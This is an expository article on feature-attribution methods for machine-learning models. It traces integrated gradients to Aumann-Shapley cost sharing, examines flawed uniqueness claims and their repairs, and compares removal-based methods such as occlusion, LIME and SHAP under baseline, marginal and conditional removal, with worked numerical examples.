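The formula for integrated gradients is older than deep learning. Economists used it to divide a joint cost among the products or customers responsible for it. The method grew out of Aumann and Shapley's *Values of Non-Atomic Games* (1974), which studies games with so many players that no single one has a noticeable effect. According to *Potential, consistency, and cost allocation prices* (2004), Billera, Heath and Raanan turned this theory into a way of setting prices. Their 1978 paper applied it to internal telephone bills. Billera and Heath's *Allocation of Shared Costs* (1982) then proved that exactly one procedure has four desirable properties, and Mirman and Tauman published a similar axiomatic treatment the same year. *An Axiomatic Approach to the Allocation of a Fixed Cost Through Prices* suggests using the resulting prices for regulated monopolies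 and public agencies.

The Aumann-Shapley price of a product is its marginal cost, averaged as a firm increases the output of all its products from zero to their actual levels in fixed proportions. Marginal cost is the cost of producing slightly more of the product. Multiplying the price by the quantity produced gives the product's share of the total cost. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero is the same calculation, with features in place of products and a model in place of the cost function.

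Sundararajan and colleagues used this connection for the first of two claims:

1. Path methods are the only attribution methods that always satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness.
2. Integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* cites Friedman's *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (2004) for its claim about path methods, and argues that attribution is mathematically equivalent to cost sharing with the baseline fixed at zero. Friedman's theorem concerns additive methods, in which the cost shares for the sum of two cost functions equal the sum of the shares for each. The theorem represents each additive method as a sum of path methods, not as a single path. An earlier paper by Friedman describes additive methods as weighted averages of possibly infinitely many paths.

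Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that averages over several paths can also satisfy all the axioms. In the earlier example x1² × x2, moving x1 first gave the full 12 to x2, and moving x2 first gave it to x1. Averaging the two orders gives each feature its Shapley value, 6, whereas integrated gradients gives 8 to x1 and 4 to x2. Both methods satisfy the six axioms of the 2017 paper. So even if both claims were correct, they would single out integrated gradients only among methods that use one path.

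### Where the borrowed theorem fails

Lundstrom and colleagues show that Friedman's theorem, which covers smooth functions, relies on the cost never decreasing as a demand grows and on cost shares never being negative. Both conditions are reasonable for cost sharing, since meeting a larger demand never costs less and a negative share would be odd. But a neural network's output can fall as a feature increases, and attributions must then sometimes be negative to satisfy completeness.

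Once negative attributions are allowed, paths that double back also meet the axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues take f(x1, x2) = x1 × x2 with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), where both outputs are 0. Their path goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1), and then to (1, 0). On the first leg, x1 is 0, so changing x2 has no effect. On the second, x2 is 1, so x1 gets an attribution of 1 as it rises. On the third, x1 is 1, so x2 gets −1 as it falls. The method satisfies implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. A monotone path, on which no feature reverses direction, can't give a negative attribution here because neither slope is ever negative, and neither can an average of monotone paths. The method therefore lies outside the class that Friedman's theorem describes, and the claim about path methods is false if it refers only to monotone paths and their averages.

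The same path is a counterexample to a smaller claim in the 2017 paper, that completeness implies sensitivity (a). With the same baseline and input but the function x1 × (1 − x2), the output rises from 0 to 1, and the path gives x1 an attribution of 0 and x2 an attribution of 1. These sum to the change in output, as completeness requires, but x1 gets nothing even though it is the only feature that differs from its baseline value. This cannot happen on a monotone path, because a feature with the same value at both ends never changes along the way and so gets zero. By completeness, the one feature that differs then gets the whole change in output.

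A later uniqueness claim has a similar gap. Sundararajan and Najmi state that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies linearity, dummy, affine scale invariance, proportionality and symmetry, apart from minor technical conditions. Their list omits completeness, which economists usually build into the definition of a cost-sharing method. Without it, a method that always gives every feature zero would satisfy all five. Their proof also relies on turning every attribution problem into the difference between two cost-sharing problems. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that this fails, even with only one feature, for a method that gives the feature f(x') − f(x), the negative of the actual change. This method satisfies linearity and affine scale invariance, but it gives negative shares whenever the cost rises, so it isn't a cost-sharing method.

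To repair these results, Lundstrom and colleagues add non-decreasing positivity, an axiom that economists could take for granted. It requires that no feature gets a negative attribution if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values. This rules out the attributions of 1 and −1 for x1 × x2. The axiom also seems hard to reject for models, since a feature that only ever raised the output should not get a negative attribution.

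With this axiom, the theorem becomes correct. An attribution method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity if and only if it is an average of monotone path methods. The proof turns each attribution problem into one that Friedman's theorem covers:

1. Shift and, where necessary, flip the features so that the baseline is zero and every feature increases towards the input.
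2. Add a linear function steep enough to make the total non-decreasing. This is possible because a smooth function has bounded slopes on a bounded region.
3. Apply Friedman's theorem to the total, whose attributions are now non-negative.
4. Subtract the attributions of the linear function, which completeness, linearity and dummy already determine.

Lundstrom and colleagues extend the result to networks with ReLU and maximum components, provided the attribution exists and almost none of the paths in the average run along places where the network is not differentiable.

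They also conjecture that, without the new axiom, the methods satisfying the four original axioms are exactly the averages of path methods, monotone or not, as long as the paths have a maximum length. The maximum is needed because a path can circle the unit square any number of times before it goes to the input. For x1 × x2, each clockwise lap adds 1 to the attribution of x1 and subtracts 1 from that of x2, so an average over paths with more and more laps may not converge.

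As stated, this conjecture is too broad, at least for smooth models. One counterexample, for models with two features, adds a term to the integrated gradients attribution for x1 and subtracts the same term from the attribution for x2. The term is the mixed second derivative at a fixed point, which measures how fast the slope for x1 changes as x2 increases. It cancels in the total, is linear in the model, and is zero if the model ignores either feature, so all four axioms still hold. Suppose the model is x1 × sin(k × x2) and the fixed point has x2 = 0. The slope for x1 never exceeds 1, so no path can attribute more to x1 than the path's length. But the added term equals k, which can be arbitrarily large, so the method is not an average of paths with a maximum length. Adding a condition to the conjecture that limits the size of a feature's attribution by the size of its slopes would exclude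 this example.

### Symmetry allows other paths

The argument that only the straight line preserves symmetry starts from a sound observation. If two features both go from 0 to 1 but one runs ahead of the other along the way, some symmetric function gives them unequal attributions. For example, with x1 × x2 and the curved path (t, t²), where t runs from 0 to 1, x1 is ahead and gets 1/3, while x2 gets 2/3. Lerma and Lucas prove that on any strictly monotone path, two features that start and end at equal values must stay equal throughout, or some symmetric function will give them different attributions.

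Symmetry preservation imposes no condition on two features whose baseline values or input values differ. Lerma and Lucas use this freedom to define a path that is straight when two features share both values and usually curved when they do not. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 2), their path is (t², t + t²). For the function x1 × x2, this path gives attributions of 7/6 and 5/6, whereas integrated gradients gives 1 and 1. The axiom allows both results because the two features have different input values.

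Lerma and Lucas state that their formula always produces a monotone path, but it does not. For the input (1, 3), the path would first take x1 below zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a formula that always produces a monotone path, in which t is raised to a power that depends on how far the feature travels. So the uniqueness claim fails for monotone paths too. Lerma and Lucas describe their own counterexample as artificial and see no reason to use it instead of a straight line.

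Strengthening the symmetry axiom does not single out integrated gradients either. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn considered a version in which swapping two interchangeable features, along with their input and baseline values, must swap their attributions. They constructed a method that uses a right-angled path from (1, 0) through (2, 0) to (2, 1), its mirror image from (0, 1) through (0, 2) to (1, 2), and straight lines for all other pairs of baseline and input. This method also satisfies the stronger axiom.

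Symmetry and affine scale invariance together single out integrated gradients among methods that use a single monotone path. Affine scale invariance requires the path to keep the same shape for every baseline and input. If all the features differ from their baseline values, we can change their units and zero points so that each one goes from 0 to 1. Because the features then start and end at the same values, symmetry requires them to move together, in a straight line. The line stays straight when we change back to the original units and zero points.

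The forum post *Interpretability* uses a related argument for activity inside a network. It requires attributions to be consistent across different coordinate systems for a layer's activity, and concludes that only the straight-line path meets this requirement. Because the argument starts from Friedman's theorem, it also needs non-decreasing positivity or a similar condition.

### Do the added axioms suit models?

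Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that each of four sets of assumptions is enough to single out integrated gradients. The most important alternative is the Shapley value with removed features set to their baseline values. The last column shows which assumption excludes it.

| Methods considered | Axioms that leave only integrated gradients | What excludes the Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Those that use a single monotone path | Symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance | The restriction to one path |
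| All | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | Proportionality |
| All | Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | Symmetric monotonicity |
| All, for functions described by power series | Division of products by exponents, continuity of Taylor approximations | Division by exponents |

The results in the first three rows also hold for networks with ReLU and maximum components, wherever integrated gradients is defined. For these networks, the result in the third row further requires either non-decreasing positivity or a version of symmetric monotonicity that compares small changes in output instead of slopes.

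Affine scale invariance is the easiest addition to defend. The lender's attributions should not depend on whether a database stores the length of a credit record or the year it began, provided the lender converts the baseline too. The restriction to a single path is harder to justify as a principle of explanation. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify it on the grounds that one path takes less computation, which is a good practical reason but doesn't make an average over several paths less fair.

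Proportionality comes from settings where all contributions are of the same kind. If several people put dollars into one investment and the return depends only on the total, each person's share should be proportional to the amount they invested. Integrated gradients therefore gives 180 and 36 for (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1), a ratio of five to one, while the Shapley value gives 170 and 46. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that the axiom seems at first to suit cost sharing better than models. Adding income to years of credit history, for example, produces a meaningless total.

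Proportionality is more relevant to models when combined with affine scale invariance, because changing the units can turn any weighted sum into a plain one. Suppose the lender converts its score into a probability of approval, and the rejected applicant's probability is 70 percentage points below the average applicant's. The contributions to the score were −6 for income, −14 for history and −15 for debt. Proportionality requires the contributions to the probability to have the same ratio, so they must be −12, −28 and −30 percentage points. A lender would probably welcome this, since the explanations of the probability and the score then agree.

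The same reasoning covers neural networks with one hidden layer, whose output is a weighted sum of neurons that each respond to a weighted sum of the features. The axioms divide the change in each neuron's activity among the features in proportion to each feature's weight times its change from the baseline. This convention is sensible, but another is also defensible. If a neuron becomes active only when two features are both high, one could argue that they deserve equal credit because both were necessary, even if one has a larger weight.

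Symmetric monotonicity compares features with each other. Suppose one feature's slope in one model never exceeds another feature's slope in another model, anywhere between the baseline and the input. Then the first feature's attribution per unit of distance from its baseline must not exceed the second's. The axiom also requires zero attribution for any feature whose value equals its baseline.

For example, dummy, completeness and symmetric monotonicity determine the attributions for x1² × x2 at (2, 3) with baseline (0, 0), without a choice of path. The slope for x2 is x1², which is also the slope for x1 in the function x1³/3. That function depends only on x1, so dummy and completeness give x1 its full output of 8/3, or 4/3 per unit of distance from the baseline. Symmetric monotonicity requires x2 to get the same 4/3 per unit in the original function. Its distance is 3, so it gets 4, and completeness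 gives x1 the remaining 8 of the total output of 12. Integrated gradients produces the same attributions.

The axiom is strong because it compares different features with each other. Every method that averages over monotone paths, including the Shapley value, satisfies a weaker version that compares a feature only with itself. Comparing slopes across features is natural for pixels, which share a unit. For a loan application, it means comparing points per $10,000 of income with points per year of credit history, and it is less clear why equal numbers should lead to equal treatment.

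The remaining characterisation uses two axioms. The first divides the output of a product of powers among the features in proportion to their exponents, as in the split of 8 and 4 for x1² × x2. The Shapley value divides such products equally, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find naive when, for example, one exponent is 100 and the other is 1. One reason to split the output equally, however, is that it would be zero if either feature stayed at its baseline value. The second axiom extends the rule to more complicated functions by requiring that, as Taylor approximations (sums of such products) approach a function, their attributions approach those of the function. Together the axioms describe integrated gradients precisely, but they are a weak argument for it because the first assumes its answer for the simplest functions.

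Economists had already found that different axioms lead to different methods. In *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, Friedman and Moulin study additive methods that satisfy the dummy axiom. Among these, scale invariance and average cost pricing for similar goods, the counterpart of proportionality, single out the Aumann-Shapley method. Replacing average cost pricing with demand monotonicity, under which asking for more never reduces one's share, leads to methods based on random orderings, such as the Shapley value. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also doubt that one attribution method is best for every purpose, and use the more distinctive axioms to describe where integrated gradients is preferable.

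Even where all these axioms seem right, they ensure only that the straight-line path stays the same when a feature's unit or zero point changes. Many models take the logarithm of income rather than income, and a path that is straight in one is curved in the other. For x1 × x2 with baseline (1, 1) and input (2, 4), the output rises by 7, and integrated gradients attributes 2.5 to x1 and 4.5 to x2. If the same model receives the logarithms of the features and converts them back internally, the attributions become 2.33 and 4.67.

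Some researchers replace the straight line for other reasons. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, argue that it can produce flawed attributions. They treat the input space as curved and integrate along geodesics, the counterpart of straight lines in such a space. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts the path to the model to reduce noise, and includes a proof that symmetric features get equal attributions if they stay equal along the path. Linearity can fail when the path depends on the model, because the average of two networks may have a different path from either network alone, and its attributions then need not be the average of theirs.

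## How removal-based attribution works

Removal-based methods don't need slopes, so they also work on decision trees. In the earlier tree example, integrated gradients attributed nothing to income. Replacing the applicant's income with the baseline income lowers the score by 40 points, so a removal-based method attributes all 40 to income.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, identify 26 methods that work this way and show that three choices specify each of them:

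- **Removal:** how to run the model without some of its features, for example by setting them to zero.
- **Behaviour:** what to measure, such as the output for one input or the model's error over a whole dataset.
- **Summary:** how to turn the results for many sets of features into one number per feature.

Together, the removal rule and the measured behaviour define a set function v(S), which gives the result when the model keeps only the features in the set S. When the aim is to explain one prediction, v(S) is usually the model's output. A model with d features has 2ᵈ such sets, and the summary condenses their values into an attribution. (Some of the 26 methods return a short list of important features instead.)

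| Method | What replaces a removed feature | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zero | Output | Drop from removing one feature |
| RISE | Zero | Output | Average over random sets that contain the feature |
| LIME for images | A default value, such as grey | Output | Coefficients of an additive formula fitted to v(S) |
| LIME for tables | Random values that differ from the original | Output | The same |
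| SHAP | Values from the data | Output | Shapley value |
| Permutation test | Values from other rows of the data | Error over the dataset | Increase from removing one feature |

Any removal rule can go with any behaviour and any summary. Covert and colleagues tested 80 combinations, 68 of them new.

They also count features as removed only if v(S) does not depend on the features' original values. LIME for tables breaks this rule because when it removes a "yes" from a yes-or-no question, it always puts in "no", which reveals the original answer. Blurring part of a photograph, which two of the 26 methods do, also breaks the rule, because a large object such as a mountain remains recognisable.

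### Mill's method of difference

Covert and colleagues trace the idea of removal to the method of difference, which the philosopher John Stuart Mill described in the nineteenth century. If two cases differ in only one respect, and an outcome occurs in only one of them, that difference is at least part of the cause. Psychologists use the term "subtractive counterfactual" for the similar habit of imagining an outcome without one of its possible causes.

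Models suit this reasoning well because an analyst can rerun a model with everything else held fixed. Mill's method assumes that a circumstance can simply be absent, but a model needs a replacement value for every removed feature.

Integrated gradients is not among the 26 methods. Covert and colleagues describe gradient methods as measuring the effect of infinitesimal changes to the input, whereas removal-based methods take away whole features. In *Propagation-based explanations*, a lecture from their course on explainable AI, Covert and Lee (2022) also treat gradient methods as a separate family. The distinction is less obvious for integrated gradients than for the plain gradient, because the infinitesimal changes in integrated gradients add up to the whole distance from the baseline to the input.

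The two families differ more clearly in which inputs they use. With a fixed baseline, a removal-based attribution depends only on the model's outputs at hybrid inputs, in which each feature has either its actual value or its baseline value. Integrated gradients depends on the model's gradients at points where all the features are partway between their actual and baseline values.

### Occlusion and the Shapley value

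For x1² × x2, with input (2, 3) and baseline (0, 0), the set function has four values:

| Features kept | Input to the model | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 |
| x1 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| x2 | (0, 3) | 0 |
| Both | (2, 3) | 12 |

Removing either x1 or x2 from the full input lowers the output from 12 to 0. Occlusion therefore gives each feature 12, for a total of 24, which is twice the actual change in output. The model 2 × x1 × x2 has the same output for each of the four combinations of present and removed features. Every removal-based method with this baseline therefore gives both models the same attributions, although integrated gradients gives them different ones.

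Occlusion double counts whenever two features are both necessary. Suppose a lender's model outputs 1 (approve) for applicants who have both a job and a deposit, and 0 (reject) for everyone else. Removing either feature from an approved applicant lowers the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each feature an attribution of 1. These attributions add up to 2, although the output for an applicant with both features is only 1 higher than for an applicant with neither.

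Occlusion has the opposite problem when either feature is enough. If the lender approves anyone with a job or a deposit, an applicant with both still gets the loan after losing one of them. Both features therefore get zero, even though an applicant with neither would be rejected. Mill's method has the same weakness if one changes a single circumstance at a time.

The Shapley value avoids both mistakes by adding the features one at a time in a random order. Each feature gets the change in v when it joins, averaged over all possible orders:

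φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S that does not contain feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. There are |S|! ways to arrange the features before i and (d − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it, out of d! orders in total. In any single order, the changes add up to the difference between v with all features and v with none, so their averages over all orders add up to the same difference.

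Baseline Shapley is the Shapley value when removed features take their baseline values:

v(S) = f(x_S, x'_R)

Here x_S stands for the actual values of the kept features and x'_R for the baseline values of the removed ones. For x1² × x2, Baseline Shapley gives each feature 6, the average over the two orders calculated earlier. In the AND example the feature that joins last gets the full 1, and in the OR example the feature that joins first gets it, so each feature averages 1/2 in both cases.

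A third feature shows how the weights work. Suppose the lender requires a job and either a deposit or a guarantor, and an applicant has all three. Adding the job brings approval unless it comes first, which happens in a third of the orders, so the job gets 2/3. Adding the deposit brings approval only if the job is already there and the guarantor is not. This happens in one of the six orders, so the deposit gets 1/6, and so does the guarantor. Occlusion gives the job 1 and the other two features 0. These values also add up to the correct total, but they give the deposit and the guarantor no credit, although the applicant needs one of them.

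Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only this formula satisfies the completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity axioms when these axioms apply to the set function v instead of the model. For example, a feature that never changes v gets zero attribution under the dummy axiom.

The proof, which Sarpong and Commey outline, builds every set function from simple ones that equal 1 if all members of a group of features are present and 0 otherwise. In each simple function, features outside the group must get zero and the members must share the 1 equally. The attributions for any other function are the sum of the attributions for its pieces. For example, OR equals x1 + x2 − x1 × x2 when each feature is 0 or 1. Each feature gets 1 from its own term and −1/2 from the product, for a total of 1/2.

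The theorem does not rule out integrated gradients, which satisfies similar axioms but uses more of the model than its set function. Sundararajan and Najmi state a separate uniqueness result for models, in which only Baseline Shapley satisfies linearity, dummy, affine scale invariance, demand monotonicity and symmetry, given minor technical conditions. This result omits completeness from its axioms, the same gap as in their result for integrated gradients.

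### How LIME and RISE summarise

LIME runs the model many times, each time with a random set of features removed. It then fits a constant and one coefficient per feature so that, for each sampled set S of kept features, the constant plus the coefficients of the features in S is close to v(S). The coefficients are the attributions. The fit gives some sets more weight than others and usually includes a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero.

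Covert and colleagues show that, without the penalty, the choice of weights can turn LIME into other methods:

- **Equal weight on the full set and the sets that lack one feature, and none on the rest:** occlusion.
- **Equal weight on all sets:** the Banzhaf value, which averages a feature's contribution over all sets of the other features. Its shares need not add up to the change in output. For an AND of three features, each gets 1/4.
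- **A weight of (d − 1) / [C × |S| × (d − |S|)], where C is the number of sets of the same size as S:** the Shapley value.

KernelSHAP, a widely used method for estimating Shapley values, uses the last of these. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the formula must match the model exactly in those two cases.

RISE scores a feature by averaging the model's output over random sets that contain the feature, but it does not subtract the average over sets that lack it. Its scores are therefore useful only for comparing features. For example, suppose a model returns x1 and ignores x2, both features are 1, and the baseline is 0. If RISE keeps each feature half the time, x1 gets a score of 1 and x2 gets 1/2, whereas Occlusion and Baseline Shapley give x2 a score of 0.

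The Shapley value's main drawback is the amount of computation it takes. With a fixed baseline, occlusion runs the model once per feature and once on the full input. An exact Shapley value requires running the model on all 2ᵈ subsets of d features, which is over a million runs for 20 features. Software usually samples random orders instead, and halving the typical error takes four times as many samples. For decision trees, TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to calculate exact values quickly.

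### Three ways to remove a feature

Shapley's theorem takes the set function as given, so it offers no guidance on how to remove a feature. Three rules are common:

| Rule | v(S) | Source of the replacement values |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | f(x_S, x'_R) | One reference input |
| Marginal | E[f(x_S, X_R)] | Random rows of the data, whatever the kept features are |
| Conditional | E[f(X) given X_S = x_S] | Rows of the data that match the kept features |

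Here X is a random input from the data, R is the set of removed features and E stands for the average.

Consider all three for the rejected applicant's three years of credit history, using the lender's original formula. With the average applicant's ten years as the baseline, removing the history raises the score by 14 points, as before. Marginal removal substitutes every applicant's history in turn. The score again rises by 14 on average, because the formula is linear and the average history is ten years. Conditional removal substitutes only the histories of applicants with the same income and debt. If those histories average five years, the score rises by 4 on average.

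Lundberg and Lee proposed conditional removal when they introduced SHAP in 2017, with marginal removal as a practical approximation. According to Covert and colleagues, marginal removal later became the default in the SHAP software. The two rules agree if the features are independent. If the model is also linear, both agree with a baseline of the features' averages. Covert and colleagues note that these assumptions rarely both hold for the complex models that people most want to explain.

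Marginal removal gives the same result as calculating Baseline Shapley for many baselines from the data and averaging the attributions. An earlier method, Quantitative Input Influence, instead draws each removed feature from a separate row. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this can change the sum of the attributions. In their example, a model multiplies two features that are both 0 in half of the data and both 1 in the other half. The average output is 1/2 when both features come from the same row but 1/4 when each comes from its own row. At the input (1, 1), where the output is 1, the attributions therefore add up to 1/2 with whole rows and 3/4 with separate draws.

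### Credit for features the model never uses

Conditional removal can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with the function x2² and the input (5, 5). Almost all of the data is (1, 1) and (1, 2) in equal numbers, and (5, 5) is extremely rare.

| | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| v with no features | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| v with x1 only | 2.5 | 25 |
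| v with x2 only | 25 | 25 |
| v with both | 25 | 25 |
| Attribution for x1 | 0 | 11.25 |
| Attribution for x2 | 22.5 | 11.25 |

Only the rare row has x1 = 5, so knowing x1 reveals that x2 is 5 as well. Under conditional removal, x1 therefore changes the set function without affecting the model. Shapley's theorem gives zero to features that never change the set function, so x1 can receive credit without contradicting it.

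Conditional removal satisfies linearity as long as the list of features stays the same. Sundararajan and Najmi also use this data to argue that it violates linearity. They add the function x1 to x2² and find that x2 gets 13.25, whereas the separate functions gave it 22.5 and 0. But they calculated the separate attributions with only one feature in each explanation. If both features are included in every explanation, x2 gets 11.25 from x2² and 2 from x1, which add up to 13.25. The example shows instead that adding an unused feature to the list changes the attributions of the others.

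Another of their examples, which is harder to explain away, uses the function 100 × x1 + x2 and data consisting of (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) in equal numbers. The attribution to x2 is about 16.1 at the input (1, 0) and about −7.9 at (1, 1). Raising x2 from 0 to 1 increases the output but lowers x2's attribution by 24, so a reader could wrongly conclude that high values of x2 lower the model's output. The reversal happens because x2 = 0 only occurs with x1 = 1, so it indicates a high output.

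The same problem arises with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict how diabetes would progress over a year, using ten features for each of 442 patients. Training dropped seven of the features and kept body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional removal still gave credit to the seven unused features, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero.

Part of this credit may have come from how they estimated the averages. They looked for patients whose values matched exactly, but few patients share the same value of a continuous measurement. If every value of the explained input is unique in the data, any one feature identifies the patient, and all features get equal credit whatever the model does. Counting patients with similar values as matches reduced this problem, but the attributions then depended on how similar the values had to be.

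Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect without relying on exact matches. They trained a linear model on health data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. They estimated the conditional averages by assuming the features followed a multivariate normal distribution. Body mass index still got credit, and the other features got less than when it was left out of the explanation. The credit therefore comes from conditional removal itself, because body mass index carries information about features the model uses.

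### The case for conditional removal

Covert and colleagues defend conditional removal because v(S) should be a sensible prediction from the features in S. For example, a model might put the risk of default at 10% for high earners with little debt and 50% for those with a lot. If 80% of high earners have little debt, the risk for a high earner with unknown debt is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%, which is what conditional removal gives. If only half of all applicants have little debt, marginal removal gives 30%, which would be right only if income and debt were unrelated.

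For a given model and data distribution, conditional removal is provably the only rule consistent with the laws of probability. Marginal removal is consistent with them for the real data only if the features are independent. A fixed baseline corresponds to an artificial data distribution in which nearly every example has the baseline values.

Conditional removal also gives attributions a meaning in information theory. If the model's probabilities are correct, v(S) is the true probability of the outcome given the features in S. Its logarithm measures how unsurprising the outcome is. For example, if learning someone's debt raises the probability of the actual outcome from 1/4 to 1/2, it provides one bit of information. In this sense, x2 = 0 deserves its credit in the earlier example because it reveals that x1 is 1. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that real models are rarely optimal, so the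 link to information is approximate.

As further support, they cite the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who found that people imagining how a bad event could have gone differently tend to replace a surprising detail with a more likely one. Conditional removal likewise gives more weight to likelier alternatives. This argument is weaker because people's habits in assigning blame are not evidence of how a model works.

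The conditional averages are hard to estimate in practice. One solution is to train a second model, called a surrogate, to reproduce the first model's outputs when some features are hidden. Covert and colleagues tested this on census data with only 12 features, so they could train a separate model for every set of features and use the resulting explanations as the standard. The surrogate's explanations were the closest to the standard on average, although some had large errors. Marginal removal was sometimes competitive, but fixed default values usually gave very different explanations.

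Conditional removal also makes occlusion's OR problem worse, because the remaining features can reveal what is missing. When Covert and colleagues used a surrogate to remove single pixels from an image of a handwritten 4, the model's error hardly changed and the heatmap was noisy. They suggest this is probably because the pixels are strongly correlated. The Shapley value gave a much clearer heatmap with the same surrogate, since it also measures the effect of adding a pixel when few others are present.

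### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that neither rule is right in general. They call marginal removal "true to the model" because it describes how the model responds to its inputs, and conditional removal "true to the data" because it also reflects how the features are related in the world. Their example is the model x1 + 2 × x2 + 3 × x3 at the input (1, 1, 1), where each feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Marginal removal gives the model's coefficients, 1, 2 and 3, whatever the correlations between features. If x2 and x3 have a correlation of 0.8, conditional removal gives 1, 2.4 and 2.6, because x2 and x3 each get some credit for the information they carry about the other.

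The argument for marginal removal is partly causal. In 2019 Janzing and colleagues pointed out that an analyst who sets one of a model's inputs is intervening on it. Typing a lower debt into the lender's software does not change the income field, so the other inputs should keep their usual distribution. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) supports this view and adds that conditional removal turns correlations into causal effects that do not exist. The direction of these effects even depends on which feature is set, so setting income appears to change debt and setting debt appears to change income. This is a strong objection to using conditional removal to describe what a model does. It is weaker against the argument from information, which concerns what a feature reveals and makes no causal claim.

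Chen and colleagues tested the two rules on a model that predicts loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by attribution and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. This result was almost guaranteed because the model is linear in the log odds, so a feature's marginal attribution is exactly the change in log odds from setting that feature to its average. The test confirms that marginal attributions measure the effect of setting features to their averages, but doesn't show that this is the right effect to measure.

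Conditional removal worked better in their other experiment. They used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They then trained a sparse linear model, which tends to give weight to a few genes in each correlated group and none to the rest. Ranking genes by conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal attributions. This is useful to a biologist choosing genes to test, because a gene the model gave no weight may still be the one that affects the response.

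However, marginal removal worked about as well when Chen and colleagues trained another linear model with a method that spreads weight across correlated genes. Training this model took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. Covert and colleagues later found further support for conditional removal in breast cancer data from 510 patients. They ranked 100 genes with each of their methods and trained new models on the highest-ranked ones. The most useful genes overall were those ranked highest by Shapley values with a surrogate.

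Supporters of marginal removal, including Sundararajan and Najmi, also warn that conditional removal could make a model appear to use a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity, when it never does. Chen and colleagues consider this behaviour useful, because a model can depend on ethnicity indirectly, for example through an applicant's address. Supporters of conditional removal object that marginal removal runs the model on combinations of values that could never occur.

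It makes sense to calculate both conditional and marginal attributions for a bias audit. A conditional attribution cannot show whether the model uses ethnicity or only features related to it, just as x1 and x2 both got 11.25 when only x2 mattered. A marginal attribution gives an unused feature zero, but it cannot show that another feature is standing in for it. If ethnicity gets credit under conditional removal but zero for every applicant under marginal removal, one of the features the model does use is probably standing in for it, and the auditor can look for that feature.

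## Where the two families give different numbers

A single baseline determines how to remove a feature, but integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley can still disagree when they share one. In the earlier example of x1² × x2 at (2, 3) with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients attributes 8 to x1 and 4 to x2, while Baseline Shapley attributes 6 to each.

The disagreement comes entirely from interactions between features. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves that, for a given baseline, a model can be written in only one way as the sum of a constant, an effect of each feature on its own, and an interaction for each group of two or more features. An interaction depends only on the features in its group, and it is zero whenever any of them has its baseline value.

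For (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1), again with a baseline of zero, the output is 125 with x1 alone, 1 with x2 alone and 216 with both, so the interaction is 216 − 125 − 1 = 90. Both methods attribute the 125 to x1 and the 1 to x2. Baseline Shapley divides the 90 equally, for totals of 170 and 46. Integrated gradients attributes 55 of it to x1 and 35 to x2, for totals of 180 and 36.

### How each method divides a product

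Baseline Shapley divides every interaction equally because an interaction stays at zero until the last member of its group joins. In a random order, each member is equally likely to be last. Each member's share therefore depends only on the interaction's value at the explained input, not on its formula.

For integrated gradients the formula matters, and the simplest case is a product of powers:

f(x) = x1^m1 × x2^m2 × ... × xd^md

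Let the baseline be zero and let M be the sum of the exponents. (For any other baseline, the same argument works with each feature's distance from its baseline value.) The derivation has three steps:

1. At position α on the straight line, every feature is α times its final value, so the output is αᴹ × f(x).
2. For a product of powers, a feature's value times its slope equals its exponent times the output. At position α, the feature's final value times its slope is therefore mᵢ × αᴹ⁻¹ × f(x).
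3. The average of αᴹ⁻¹ between 0 and 1 is 1/M.

This gives

IGᵢ = (mᵢ / M) × f(x)

Baseline Shapley instead gives f(x)/k to each of the k features whose exponent is above zero. Both methods are linear, so one can attribute a polynomial term by term. For (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1), each cell below lists the attributions for x1 and x2:

| Term | Value | Integrated gradients | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
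| x1³ | 125 | 125 and 0 | 125 and 0 |
| 3 × x1² × x2 | 75 | 50 and 25 | 37.5 and 37.5 |
| 3 × x1 × x2² | 15 | 5 and 10 | 7.5 and 7.5 |
| x2³ | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Total | 216 | 180 and 36 | 170 and 46 |

The gap grows with the difference between the exponents. For x1¹⁰⁰ × x2 at (2, 2), where the output is 2¹⁰¹, integrated gradients attributes 100/101 of the output to x1, and Baseline Shapley attributes half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prefer the uneven split, which fits the fact that halving x1 would divide the output by 2¹⁰⁰, while halving x2 would divide it by only 2.

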